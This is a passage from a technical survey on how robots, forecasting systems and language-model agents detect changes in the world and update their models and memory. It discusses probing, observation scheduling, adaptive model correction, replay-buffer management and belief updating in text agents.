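The method helped most when evidence was scarce and when faults were severe. With no test runs after the alarm, the average return on four of the robots was 0.91, against 0.77 for the best competing method. With motors at 20 per cent strength, and test runs allowed, it was 0.85 against 0.69. The advantage disappears as the robot makes more test runs, because the new data replace what the method had extracted from the probes.

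Mild faults are harder because they barely change the response to a probe. In simulations of a two-legged walker and a racing car, the method had the smallest loss of return when parts were at 30 per cent strength, but tied with two other methods at 70 per cent. It ranked fifth of eight on a battery system, whose response isn't proportional to the fault, so it gave wrong estimates of the fault's size with high confidence. In an inventory simulation where suppliers delivered only part of each order, it wrongly classed 4 to 8 per cent of contracts as ready, compared with about 1 per cent or less for the best alternative.

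Another test calibrated the method on one fault strength and applied it to four others. It generally corrected faulty robots better than competing methods did, but its total loss over all trials, including those with healthy robots, was higher than the best competing method's at every strength.

The researchers removed one component at a time and found that the gate contributed most. Choosing probes by risk reduction per unit cost helped so little that the benefit showed up only in results pooled over many systems. On the power grid, choosing probes at random appeared to work better, although there were too few runs to be sure. The selection rule is well founded in theory, but these experiments give only weak evidence that it matters in practice.

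### Targeted observation in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters face a similar choice when they have only a few aircraft to observe a whole ocean. In *targeted observation*, they collect extra data where it should most improve the forecast of a particular event. American crews have flown into hurricanes since 1947, according to NOAA's *Targeted Observations Project*, and in 1982 researchers began flying around the storms to improve computer forecasts.

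An ensemble lets forecasters estimate how much an observation will help before anyone makes it. In the earlier example with two towns, the forecast for town B had a variance of 1 and a covariance of 2 with the temperature in town A. A thermometer reading in A reduces B's variance by the squared covariance divided by the variance of the innovation, 4/5 = 0.8, which leaves 0.2. The formula doesn't depend on the value of the reading, so forecasters can apply it in advance. They use it to compare possible flight paths over the Pacific by how much observations along each path would reduce the variance of the forecast for the United States a few days later.

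In *Impact of Targeted Winter Storm Reconnaissance Dropwindsonde Data*, Hamill, Yang and colleagues (2013) tested whether flights chosen this way improve winter forecasts. In early 2011, crews on 98 flights released 776 dropsondes, instruments that measure the air as they fall. The researchers ran ECMWF's forecasting system for the whole period with and without these data. The forecasts were about equally good, even in the regions where forecasters had expected severe weather.

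Trials around 2000 had improved most of the targeted forecasts. Hamill and colleagues suggest that dropsondes now add less because models are better and satellite data are denser, and that a few dropsondes may cover too little of the area that matters. Majumdar's *A Review of Targeted Observations* (2016) reports that outside the tropics the extra data typically reduced forecast errors by less than 10 per cent on average.

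Hurricane forecasts have gained more from extra observations. Scientific American's *Daring Hurricane Hunter Flights Make Forecasts More Accurate* describes a study by Melissa Piper and Ryan Torn in which data from NOAA's jets made forecasts up to 24 per cent more accurate. In University at Albany's *New Study Shows Hurricane Hunter Flights Significantly Increase Forecast Accuracy*, Torn explains that weaker storms tend to have larger forecast errors, so extra observations can improve their forecasts more. NOAA's *New drone data improves hurricane intensity forecasts* reports that drone data improved intensity forecasts by about 10 per cent in tests on ten storms.

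Flights over the Pacific now also target atmospheric rivers, the bands of moist air that bring heavy rain to the American West Coast. CW3E, a research centre in San Diego, found that dropsondes improved ECMWF's rain forecasts for California, most clearly three to four days ahead (CW3E, 2025). In NOAA's trials, rain forecasts for the western states improved by 1.6 to 3.2 per cent in the 2024 season. In 2026, dropsonde and other aircraft data reduced the error in predicted moisture transport at the coast by about 3.6 per cent one day ahead and 6.9 per cent five days ahead.

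The benefit of a check depends on what the forecaster would know without it. A robot that can observe an aisle only by driving down it probably has more to gain than a weather centre that already has millions of observations. Additional checks also bring diminishing returns. *Sparse Sensor Placement for Reducing Forecast Errors in Ensemble Kalman Filtering* (2026) used three methods to select five extra observation sites one after another, and reports that the first site had the largest impact with all three.

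### How often to check

If a change leaves no trace, the robot has only the elapsed time to tell it when to check again. Suppose people move a pallet $r$ times per hour on average. Each check costs $c$, and each hour in which the robot's map is wrong costs $L$ (here a loss, not a return). If the robot checks every $T$ hours, the checks cost $c/T$ per hour. The chance of a move between two checks is about $rT$, and a move comes on average halfway through the interval, which leaves the map wrong for $T/2$ hours. The expected loss per interval is $L \times rT \times T/2$. Dividing by $T$ and adding the cost of the checks gives the total cost per hour:

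$$C(T) = \frac{c}{T} + \frac{LrT}{2}$$

Setting the derivative, $-c/T^2 + Lr/2$, to zero gives the best interval:

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{rL}}$$

With $c = 1$, $L = 50$ and $r = 0.01$ per hour, the robot should check every 2 hours. Checking and staleness then each add 0.5 per hour to the total loss, which comes to 1. Checking every hour or every four hours would raise the total to 1.25, so rough estimates of the three numbers are good enough.

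The approximation requires $rT$ to be small. If moves happen at random and the pallet never returns to its old position, the exact share of time in which the map is wrong is

$$1 - \frac{1 - e^{-rT}}{rT}.$$

For the pallet this is 0.99 per cent, against 1 per cent in the approximation. But for a trolley that people move 100 times an hour, with the same costs, the formula gives a check every 72 seconds. The checks alone would cost 50 per hour, and the total would be about 78. Never checking costs only 50, because the map can't be wrong for more than the whole hour. The robot should stop tracking the trolley and look for it when needed. In general, regular checks aren't worthwhile if $c$ is larger than $L/r$, because the result of a check stays accurate for only $1/r$ hours on average.

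The formula also fails if changes cluster. If forklifts work only at night, one check in the morning is better than twelve spread over the day. If the loss comes all at once, when the robot acts on the wrong position, the robot should check just before acting. Similarly, a language-model agent can re-read a file before writing to it.

Research on the *age of information* studies the same problem for sensors that report over a network. The age is the time since the newest available report was made. With a report every $T$ hours and no delay, it averages $T/2$, the same term as in the cost formula. If reports queue for a busy connection, sending them more often can increase the age. *Information Aging through Queues* (2018) derives the best sampling policy for any penalty that never decreases with age, so the loss doesn't have to be a fixed amount per hour. A related measure, the *age of incorrect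 information*, counts only time during which the estimate is wrong, so it matches $L$ more closely. *Utilizing the Perceived Age to Maximize Freshness in Query-Based Update Systems* (2026) lists it among its references.

### Dividing checks among many things

A robot with hundreds of pallets on its map can't check each one whenever the formula recommends it. Search engines have the same problem with their stored copies of web pages. Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that visiting all pages equally often keeps more copies up to date on average than visiting pages in proportion to how often they change. According to *IntelligentWeb Agent for Search Engines* (2013), this is because a crawler using the proportional method wastes visits on pages that change too fast for it to keep up.

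Suppose one page changes once a day on average and another nine times, and the crawler can make ten visits a day:

| Policy | Visits to slow page | Visits to fast page | Slow copy current | Fast copy current | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1 | 9 | 63.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Equal | 5 | 5 | 90.6% | 46.4% | 68.5% |
| Best | 3.1 | 6.9 | 85.5% | 55.9% | 70.7% |

With only one visit a day, the best policy is to visit the page that changes slowly and ignore the one that changes fast. *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (2020) notes that the best policy often ignores pages that change too frequently. This assumes every page matters equally. A robot can't ignore a fast-moving object in its path. If it doesn't track the object, it has to treat the object's position as unknown.

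The agent also has to estimate change rates from its checks. A check shows whether something has changed since the last one, but not how many times. If a page changes twice between visits on average, 86 per cent of visits find a change, and counting one change for each of those visits gives less than half the true rate. *Change Rate Estimation and Optimal Freshness in Web Page Crawling* (2020) presents two methods that update the estimate after each visit and converge to the true rate.

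### Deadlines from the model's own errors

An agent may also need a new observation because its predictions have become inaccurate, even if nothing unexpected has happened. *Certified World Models as Sensing Clocks* (Wang, 2026) calculates how long a learned model can run without a new observation. In calibration runs, Wang measures the model's error after one step, two steps and so on, and takes a high quantile of the errors at each number of steps. The deadline for the next observation is the largest number of steps for which this quantile stays within a set tolerance.

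For the model Wang tested, the deadline was only two or three steps. An estimate based only on how fast small errors grow would have been about ten times longer, because it leaves out the new errors the model makes at every step.

Deadlines that vary with the situation helped when the agent had some warning. In one simulation, a cue indicated which periods were likely to be eventful. With the same number of observations, the error exceeded the tolerance in up to 16 per cent of eventful periods under Wang's method and up to 72 per cent under a fixed schedule. In another test, where the agent observed about every second step, a fixed schedule caught hazards in time just as well. A simpler deadline taken directly from past errors also matched Wang's on the learned model.

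### What a probe costs

A probe takes time from other work. Nguyen and Huynh deduct 0.01 per step, so an eight-step probe loses 0.08 on a scale where a perfectly executed task is worth 1. A stronger push gives a clearer response but would put more wear on a real machine. In their tests, strengthening the push from 0.10 to 0.25 reduced the error in the estimated motor strength from 0.26 to 0.19 and raised the return from 0.89 to 0.93. Strengthening the push to 0.35 reduced the error slightly more but left the return almost unchanged.

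Side effects are harder to account for. In the simulations, each probe started from a saved state, but a real robot can't reset the world. If it nudges a pallet to find out how heavy it is, it may move the pallet. Several of the simulated probes limited their net effect by using pushes that cancel out, such as steering left and then equally far right. Some probes would still be unsafe, such as a car testing its brakes at full force in dense traffic.

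Checks take the least extra effort when they use movements or sensors the agent needs anyway. If the robot can look into an aisle on its way to another job, the cost of a check might fall from 1 to 0.25. The best interval then drops from two hours to one, and the total cost per hour halves. For winter storms, Hamill and colleagues similarly propose having existing satellites scan the important regions more often, because a flight over the central Pacific typically uses tens of thousands of dollars' worth of fuel.

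## Updating the model when the world works differently

A probe may reveal that a motor is weak, but correcting the state estimate doesn't correct the model's prediction of how far each drive will move the robot. Suppose the model predicts 2.0 metres per drive and the robot covers only 1.7. If the robot corrects its position with a gain of 0.5 after every drive, the estimate settles 0.3 metres ahead of the true position, and each new reading falls 0.6 metres short of the forecast. The error is larger in planning, where a forecast over ten drives without a new reading ends up 3.3 metres too far ahead.

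A fault in the model typically produces innovations (differences between observations and predictions) that keep the same sign. Bonavita (2021), in *Exploring the structure of time-correlated model errors*, looked for a similar pattern in the corrections that ECMWF's data assimilation makes to each forecast. If the gain is optimal and the model's errors are random, successive corrections are uncorrelated. In August 2019, however, the corrections followed a 24-hour cycle, strongest near the ground, which suggests that the model repeats an error every day.

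Updates can range from adjusting one number to replacing the whole model. A small adjustment needs little data and can do little damage, but it fixes only the kind of error it was designed to correct.

### Estimating a parameter along with the state

*State augmentation* adds an unknown parameter to the quantities that a filter estimates. For the weak motor, this could be the motor's strength $g$, where a command to drive $a$ metres moves the robot $g \times a$ metres. Suppose the robot knows its starting position exactly and assumes a strength of 1.0 with a variance of 0.04. Its distance sensor also has a variance of 0.04.

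For a command of 2 metres, the variance of the forecast position is 2² × 0.04 = 0.16, and its covariance with the strength is 2 × 0.04 = 0.08. The innovation's variance is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20, so the gain is 0.8 for position and 0.4 for strength. The sensor then measures 1.7 metres, an innovation of −0.3, which lowers the estimated strength to 0.88. If the next reading is also exact, a second drive lowers the estimate to 0.86, close to the true value of 0.85.

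A robot that never uses the motor can't correct this estimate, just as it can't detect a dormant fault. Control engineers use the term *persistent excitation* for commands and movements varied enough to identify every parameter. The parameter also needs some process noise to keep the filter from diverging.

Engineers have adjusted controllers during operation since the 1960s, in a field called adaptive control. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, demonstrate one such controller on a simulated joint whose damping suddenly drops to a hundredth of its former value. The controller quickly retunes itself and keeps following the target movement. They note that many adaptive controllers can do this without persistent excitation (input varied enough to identify every parameter), because they learn only what the task requires. The controller's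 parameters may never reach the true values, so a robot can track well without having identified its fault.

### Estimating the model's error directly

Often nobody knows which parameter has changed, or the model doesn't contain it. *Weak-constraint 4D-Var* instead estimates the error that the model makes at each step. It adds this error, $\eta$, to every step of the dynamics, so that $s_{t+1} = f(s_t) + \eta$. It then looks for the starting state and the error that together minimise

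$$J(s_0,\eta) = \tfrac12 (s_0-\bar s_0)^{T} P^{-1}(s_0-\bar s_0) + \tfrac12\sum_{t}\big(y_t-h(s_t)\big)^{T}R^{-1}\big(y_t-h(s_t)\big) + \tfrac12(\eta-\bar\eta)^{T}Q^{-1}(\eta-\bar\eta).$$

The first two terms are the same as in ordinary 4D-Var. The third grows as the error moves away from its previous estimate $\bar\eta$, and $Q$ determines how far it can move.

Several readings in a row help to distinguish a wrong starting state from a wrong model. If the robot starts 0.3 metres behind its estimated position, the reading after each of three drives is 0.3 metres short of the forecast. If the motor is weak, the gap grows from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9 metres. The method would account for this growing gap with an $\eta$ of about −0.3 metres per drive. That correction has the wrong sign when the robot reverses, as does the running total that An and colleagues add to a learned model's predictions, whereas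 a parameter for motor strength would work in both directions.

In 2020, ECMWF used the error term only in the stratosphere, where the model's errors cover large areas and change slowly. Bonavita tested it at all heights. When he restarted the estimate from zero in every 12-hour window, the corrections to the forecast became only 2 to 3 per cent smaller. Carrying the estimate forward from one window to the next worked better for slow errors but averaged out the daily cycle. Using the estimate from 24 hours earlier removed slightly more of the error near the ground.

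The error term could also fit the wrong data. The runs that carried the estimate forward matched aircraft temperatures much better on average, but at some heights they matched weather balloons worse. Bonavita thinks this was probably because aircraft readings, which are far more numerous, dominated the analysis, and the method adjusted the model towards that analysis.

A neural network can estimate a model error that varies with the weather. *Development of an offline and online hybrid model* (2024) replaces the constant $\eta$ with a network that computes a correction from the current state, and 4D-Var estimates the network's weights together with that state. In *Batched NN 4D-Var* (2026), Farchi, Chrust and colleagues warn that if $P$ and the corresponding matrix for the weights are poorly tuned, errors in the starting state end up in the weights. They therefore take the state from an existing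 analysis and estimate only the weights.

### Retraining only the dynamics

A weak motor changes how the robot moves but not how a camera image relates to its position. A learned world model can therefore keep its encoder, which turns images into latent states, and retrain only the part that predicts the next latent state. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-TTT*, do this while the agent works:

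1. The agent plans with its current model and carries out the first five actions.
2. The frozen encoder turns the new camera image into a latent state.
3. The agent stores this result, draws a batch of 64 short sequences from everything it has stored since deployment, and adjusts the predictor to fit them better.
4. It plans again with the adjusted predictor, and keeps the changes when the next episode starts.

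The agent needs no rewards while it updates the model, because it judges predicted states with a reward model that it learned before deployment. The researchers tested eight changes, such as rotated commands and delayed actuators, in four simulated tasks. After 500 episodes, the prediction error was 83 per cent lower on average. The average task score over the whole run was 0.571, compared with 0.267 for the frozen model, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In a separate comparison with equal numbers of updates, keeping the changes to the model between episodes raised the average score from 0.273 to 0.637.

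*AdaJEPA* (2026) adapts the model within an episode. A single training step after each observed transition recovered much of the lost performance. The JEPA-TTT paper notes that AdaJEPA starts afresh in every episode, which suits temporary conditions. Another option is to freeze the whole pretrained model and train a small network to correct its latent predictions. *Sandwich-Residuals* (2026) describes an earlier system, ReDRAW, that does this with a small dataset from the new conditions.

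An agent that plans with its model benefits as soon as the model improves. But a Dreamer agent's policy was trained inside the old model, so it still acts as if the old dynamics held. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) therefore also retrains the policy inside the corrected model, with 2,048 policy updates for every real step.

### Reacting quickly without following every bump

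Any model that adapts during operation must trade off reacting quickly against ignoring brief disturbances. Suppose a robot arm corrects its predictions with a moving average of recent errors. If the newest error has a weight of 0.5, a bump that lasts three steps moves the correction 88 per cent of the way to the error it causes, which makes the predictions wrong just after the bump ends. With a weight of 0.05, the same bump moves the correction only 14 per cent of the way, but if the arm picks up a heavy load, 60 per cent of the resulting error remains after ten steps.

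Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ε-WM*, use two corrections with different memories. Leaving out an offset and a function that keeps the values within bounds, the rules for a single number are

$$F \leftarrow 0.8\,F + 0.2\,u(\varepsilon), \qquad c \leftarrow c + g\,J\,\varepsilon, \qquad g = \frac{P}{PJ^2 + r}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the latest prediction error and $u$ is a function that the model learned in training. The fast state $F$ responds at once but loses a fifth of its value at every step, so about half is left after three steps and a tenth after ten. The slow state $c$ doesn't decay. Its gain $g$ works much like a Kalman gain. $P$ is the uncertainty of the slow state, $r$ is the noise that a network assigns to the error, and $J$ is the estimated effect of the slow state on the prediction error.

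While the model is receiving observations, only the fast correction affects its one-step predictions. The slow correction doesn't reduce the errors that feed it, so a lasting error keeps adding to the slow state, whereas a brief one adds only a little. When the model predicts further ahead without observations, it applies both corrections. The fast one fades over the first steps, and the slow one stays in place.

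The full model combines three networks, called experts. Their weights stay fixed after training, so a disturbance cannot damage the networks. Each expert has its own fast and slow state, and the errors also determine how much each expert contributes.

In the tests, each model received 64 observed steps and predicted the next 40, which covered two seconds. On five simulated datasets of robots with changing loads, friction and motors, ε-WM's error was 16 to 34 per cent lower than that of the best of ten other models. On recordings of real aircraft with engine or control faults, its error was at least 13 per cent lower than every other model's.

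Further tests support the explanation. In the four steps after a lasting change, the slow state moved 1.4 to 1.9 times as far as in the four steps before, but a passing disturbance didn't make it move further than usual. Removing the fast correction raised the error at the first predicted step by 5 to 61 per cent, and removing the slow one raised the error at step 40 by 10 to 38 per cent.

The strongest competing methods were ReBAL and MOLe, both from earlier work in 2019 on *meta-learning*, which trains a model on many conditions so that it can adapt to a new one from little data. ReBAL, a recurrent network that summarises recent history, adapts quickly but loses most of its adaptation when it has to run on its own predictions. MOLe adjusts its weights by gradient steps and adds new models for new situations. It responds more slowly, but its adaptation lasts.

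ε-WM's slow correction is slow only by comparison. The model resets all its corrections before each block of 64 observations, so its memory covers about three seconds. It can infer a heavy load afresh each time, but it doesn't accumulate evidence of wear over weeks. The tests also used joint angles and similar measurements, not camera images, and the only control test was in simulation.

### Weakening old evidence at a changepoint

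A Bayesian model can react faster to a change if it becomes less certain of what it learned before. Yadav, Das and colleagues (2025), in *ARCADE*, combine a simple physics model of a robot with a learned correction. A network trained in advance turns the robot's state and command into a few features, and the correction is a weighted sum of these. Only the weights change in operation. For a single weight with feature $z$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the update of its variance $\Sigma$ is

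$$\frac{1}{\Sigma_{\text{new}}} = \frac{\gamma}{\Sigma_{\text{old}}} + \frac{z^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

If nothing has changed, $\gamma$ is 1 and evidence accumulates as usual. At a changepoint, $\gamma$ is less than 1, which the paper calls *tempering*. Suppose a weight has a variance of 0.01 after many readings, and $z$ and $\sigma^2$ are both 1. Without tempering, the next reading closes 1 per cent of the gap between prediction and observation. With $\gamma = 0.01$, it closes half.

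At each step, ARCADE allows for both a change and no change, so it doesn't have to decide at once whether a change has happened. It keeps the 5 to 15 most probable histories of past changes and averages their predictions, weighted by probability. Yadav and colleagues prove that the extra error, compared with the best fixed weights for each period between changes, grows only with the logarithm of time and in proportion to the number of changes.

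In simulations of a pole on a cart, with sudden pushes and lighter parts, the prediction error was 5.8 with tempering and 10.3 without. The researchers also flew a real quadrotor that dropped a swinging load in flight. With the heaviest load at the highest speed, the typical tracking error was 27 centimetres with a fixed model, 13.5 with ARCADE's updates but no tempering, and 12 with tempering. Most of this improvement came from other parts of the system, including a controller that responds to the model's uncertainty.

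The settings may explain the small effect. For the quadrotor, $\gamma$ at a changepoint was 0.994, so the model would discard half of its old evidence only after about 115 declared changes, which is closer to gradual forgetting than to a reset. For the cart, $\gamma$ was 0.81, and four changes would have been enough.

### Discarding old data

Dreamer agents learn from a store of past experience, the *replay buffer*, which still holds data from the old world after a change. If the buffer holds 150,000 transitions and the agent adds 10,000 new ones, only about 6 per cent of the training data comes from the changed world. Yang tested whether the agent recovers faster if it keeps only the most recent 10,000 transitions.

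A DreamerV3 agent first learned to make a simulated two-legged robot walk. Yang then either doubled gravity or halved the strength of the motors, and compared three responses. One agent carried on training with its full buffer. Another replaced its dynamics model with a fresh one, and the third discarded old data but kept its networks. The table gives the average return, the total reward per episode:

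| Change | Frames after the change | Carry on training | Fresh dynamics model | Discard old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | 0–30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubled | 30,000–90,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Motors at half strength | 0–30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Motors at half strength | 30,000–90,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |

The agent that carried on training didn't recover within 90,000 frames. The agent with a fresh dynamics model recovered, but its performance first collapsed while the model learned from scratch. Discarding data avoided that collapse. In the later period the two methods performed about equally, since the differences of 18 and 27 points lie within the variation between runs.

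Discarding data hurt performance when the change was milder, because much of the old experience was still valid. With gravity at 1.5 times normal, the agent with the full buffer recovered to a return of about 900, close to its earlier level, while the agent that discarded data reached only about 716.

An alarm alone therefore isn't enough reason to discard data. Yang's CUSUM test, which uses a trailing baseline, responds to an unusual rise in the model's prediction loss but doesn't measure how much old data has become invalid. It checks the loss every 100 frames, with a slack of 0.5 and a threshold of 8, and can't raise an alarm during its first 60 checks. Yang suggests discarding more data after larger changes but didn't test this.

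The evidence is narrow. It comes from one walking task with three runs per condition, all starting from the same trained agent, and every change was sudden. For the results in the table, Yang triggered the responses at the known moment of the change. When the detector triggered them instead, the agent recovered equally well from doubled gravity, but Yang doesn't report the same test for the weak motors.

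### Switching between stored models

Some changes recur. A forklift handles differently with and without a load, and relearning how it handles each time would be wasteful. MBCD runs a CUSUM test over a set of dynamics models and switches when another model fits better, or starts a new one if none fits. It keeps the old models intact so the agent can return to them.

Stored models work best when the new condition resembles a known one. In the ARCADE study, a rival controller called Proto-MPC blended models that had learned from fixed loads of 10, 100 and 200 grams. On flights with fixed loads between these values, its prediction error was within 1 per cent of ARCADE's. When the load swung and then dropped, Proto-MPC's tracking error was 20 centimetres in the hardest test, compared with 12 for ARCADE. No blend of fixed-load models describes a swinging load, though other differences between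 the controllers may also have contributed to the gap.

Starting a new model is riskier than returning to an old one. In Yang's test, the agent's performance fell to 171 while a new model was learning. In the ε-WM comparison, on each of two robot arms, one of MBCD's five training runs produced predictions that grew without limit.

### How updates can make a model worse

A network that trains on new conditions can lose what it learned about old ones, a failure known as *catastrophic forgetting*. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that JEPA-TTT may forget the original dynamics, and they didn't test what happens when those dynamics return. A robot that adapts to a worn motor could therefore perform badly after a mechanic replaces the motor.

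Farchi and colleagues found a related failure in weather forecasting. They trained their correction network on observations from January to October 2024, one time window after another. The best version used 48-hour windows, and its forecasts during training had errors more than 10 per cent lower on one standard measure, up to three days ahead. (These windows included observations from after the forecast's start, which an operational forecast couldn't use.) They then tested copies of the network, saved at intervals during training, on forecasts for 2025. The longer the network had trained, the worse those forecasts became, because it had adapted to recent weather without learning recurring forecast errors.

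The remedy was to draw past windows in random order and average the updates from several at a time. Networks trained this way consistently improved the 2025 forecasts. This result differs from Yang's because the physics of the atmosphere hadn't changed, so old windows still contained valid examples of the model's errors, whereas old transitions are wrong after gravity doubles. Before deleting old data, a robot could train one copy of its model on all data and another on recent data only, then compare them on new transitions that neither has used. It could also archive the old data in case the old conditions return.

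Long training can also reduce a network's ability to learn anything new, a problem called *loss of plasticity* that Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. One remedy is to reset part of the network. In Yang's tests, the existing dynamics model eventually did as well as a fresh one, so it can't have lost much of its ability to learn. But that agent had trained for only 150,000 frames, so the result is weak evidence about a robot that has been learning for years.

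An agent can also reinforce its own mistakes if it learns from its predictions as though they were observations. If no sensor covers an aisle, the analysis for that aisle is the model's forecast. Training on that analysis rewards the model for matching its own forecast, regardless of what has happened to the pallet. As Bonavita points out, everything forecasters can learn about model error this way depends on the available observations.

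An agent that retrains its encoder and predictor together can reduce prediction error by encoding different images as similar latent states. JEPA-TTT avoids this by freezing the encoder, so its prediction targets depend only on real images. Freezing the encoder doesn't protect a policy trained inside the model, which can get thousands of updates per real step and learn to exploit a model error long before a real action exposes it. An agent should therefore correct its dynamics model on real transitions before training the policy, and test the new policy in the real world before relying on it.

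### Choosing a response

An agent can rarely tell at first whether a change will last, so it makes sense to start with a correction that is easy to undo. A fast correction can take effect within a step or two. If the errors persist, the agent can estimate a parameter or retrain its dynamics model. It should discard old data only after checking that they make its predictions worse.

Larger changes also take longer to learn. Domberg and Schildbach's model car needed about 40,000 steps to adapt from simulation to reality, but about 10,000 to adapt to a single change to the real car. They describe the time as proportional to the size of the change, but they tested too few cases to establish that. At the car's 20 steps per second, adapting to even the smaller change took about eight minutes. A robot may need to slow down or stop during that time.

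The experiments above used different machines and faults, and none of them establishes where a "moderate" change becomes a "large" one. The table is therefore a rule of thumb:

| Size of change | Speed | Persistence | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Sudden | A few steps | Someone bumps the arm | Correct the state and let a fast correction decay; leave the model alone |
| Small | Gradual | Lasting | A motor wears out over months | Estimate its strength as part of the state, with some process noise |
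| Small, cause unknown | Gradual | Lasting | The robot drifts slightly to one side | Estimate a model-error term and carry it forward |
| Small | Regular cycle | Returns daily | Floors are more slippery every morning | Start from the error estimated at the same time the day before |
| Moderate | Sudden | Lasting | A new gripper changes the arm's weight | Retrain the dynamics or the last layer; keep old data |
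| Large | Sudden | Lasting | A motor loses half its strength | Retrain the dynamics on recent data; archive the rest |
| Moderate or large | Sudden | Comes and goes | A forklift picks up and puts down loads | Switch between stored models |

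## Language-model agents and outdated context and memory

An agent built on a large language model usually can't retrain itself after a change, because its weights stay fixed while it works. It has to take in the change as text. Suppose such an agent manages a warehouse's stock records, reading files, sending orders to robots and answering questions from staff. Its picture of the warehouse lies in four places, and each goes stale in its own way:

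| Place | What it holds | How it goes stale |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | General knowledge from training, such as how the stock program's commands work | The supplier changes the commands after the training ended |
| Context | The text of the current session, including files the agent has read | Someone edits a file after the agent read it |
| Memory store | Facts from past sessions, which software retrieves when they resemble the current question | A newer fact arrives, but the old one stays in the store |
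| Notes and files | The agent's own summaries and instructions | The agent adds new entries and leaves the old ones in place |

The agent can remove old text from its context. In *PABU*, Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to decide after each step whether to keep the latest observation. It completed 81 per cent of tasks in eight test environments and needed 9.5 steps on average, compared with 13 for earlier agents. However, an agent that does this might discard an observation that seemed unimportant but would later have revealed a change.

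Notes need active upkeep. Letta, which makes memory software for agents, gives an example in which the notes already held three dated corrections about office orders when a new complaint arrived. Claude Fable 5 worked out a general rule, while GPT-5.6 Luna added a fourth correction. Summaries can also lose the evidence behind them. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a study in which a memory kept an outdated conclusion but not its source. The agent couldn't correct the conclusion and did worse than with an empty memory. Saving the source first fixed the problem.

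### A written forecast in place of a number

When predictions and observations are text, an agent can't calculate the innovation (the difference between them) by subtraction, as it would have to with "the pallet is in aisle 3" and "aisle 3 is empty". Most language-model agents also don't write down what they expect before they act, so they have nothing to compare with the result.

A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its proposed action is safe, because the model can't lower its confidence in response to a change it hasn't observed. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) asked small language models how confident they were in actions they proposed, while the data behind those actions sometimes changed unseen. The models gave nearly all their proposals very high confidence, and these ratings separated safe actions from unsafe ones about as well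 as chance.

Even when the change does appear in an observation, the agent may not use it. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, studied agents that carry out household tasks in a text simulator called ALFWorld. In one example, the simulator lists a knife on the table, and the agent then reasons that it still needs to find a knife. The researchers measured what an agent believed by adding a yes-or-no question to its history, such as whether the key is in the box. They compared the scores that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word:

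$$A = y\,\big[(\ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}}) - (\ell^{0}_{\text{yes}} - \ell^{0}_{\text{no}})\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the score with the history and $\ell^0$ is the score for the same question without it. Comparing the two removes any general leaning towards "yes". The factor $y$ is +1 if the true answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no", so a positive $A$ means a correct belief.

They applied this to 100 cases in which an agent had ignored an observation. Before the agent acted, $A$ was near zero. After it acted but before it received the result, it had a strong, wrong belief about what the action had done. The result raised $A$, but not above zero. In a Kalman filter, this would be a bad forecast followed by a correction with too small a gain. The researchers call this pattern *belief inertia*. When they added a correct description of the room to the history, the agents' beliefs became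 correct and the agents succeeded more often, so they could do the tasks when their beliefs were correct.

The proposed remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update (EVU), has the agent write three short texts before each new action. The first gives the expected result of the last action. The second compares this with the observation and takes the place of the innovation (the difference between predicted and observed values). The third is a revised description of the world.

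| Agent | Success without EVU | Success with EVU |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, ALFWorld | 47.6% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, ScienceWorld | 57.8% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with further training, ALFWorld | 70.8% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with further training, ScienceWorld | 52.8% | 70.8% |

On tasks unlike those in training, EVU helped much more when the researchers trained a small model to use it (by 10.4 percentage points on average) than when they only put it in a larger model's instructions (3.3 points). More reasoning alone doesn't explain the gain, because an agent that reflected several times wrote more text but succeeded in fewer of these tasks (46.3 per cent against 49.8).

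In the published formulas, the model already has the new observation in its input when it writes down what it expected. The observation can influence the written estimate, so the estimate isn't quite a forecast. A stricter design would save the prediction before the agent acts.

### Keeping the probabilities outside the language model

*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) uses a program separate from the language model to store a probability for every possible state and update it with Bayes' theorem after each observation. The language model receives only these probabilities, not the history, and chooses the action.

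They tested it on a standard puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points and opening the other door earns 10. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the correct side 85 per cent of the time. After one sound from the left, there is an 85 per cent chance that the tiger is there, so opening the right-hand door would score an average of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points. After a second sound from the left, the chance rises to 97 per cent and the average to +6.7, so it is better to listen again before opening a door.

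With the engine, OpenAI's older GPT-4o usually listened again and found the safe door in 38 of 40 games. It found the safe door in 32 games both when it kept no belief and when it kept its belief in words, because in both cases it opened a door after the first sound. The engine's advantage may be smaller, since a second run with the same settings succeeded in only 21 of 25 games. On a larger task with 64 states, a simulated attack on a computer network, the differences in score were too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also lacked the budget for most of their planned comparisons.

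The engine also produces a usable innovation as a by-product. When it assigns a 97 per cent probability to the left, a sound from the right has a probability of only 17 per cent, so a run of such sounds would suggest that something is wrong. If the program assigns zero probability to an observation that then occurs, its model is wrong, and the engine records that.

But the engine depends on a correct and unchanging model of the world. If the tiger could switch rooms and the program didn't allow for it, then after ten sounds from the left, the program would need ten from the right to return to even odds. This is the same failure as with the pallet the engineer assumed would never move. Someone also has to list every possible state in advance, which is feasible for two doors but not for an office.

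### Separate records for the situation and the rules

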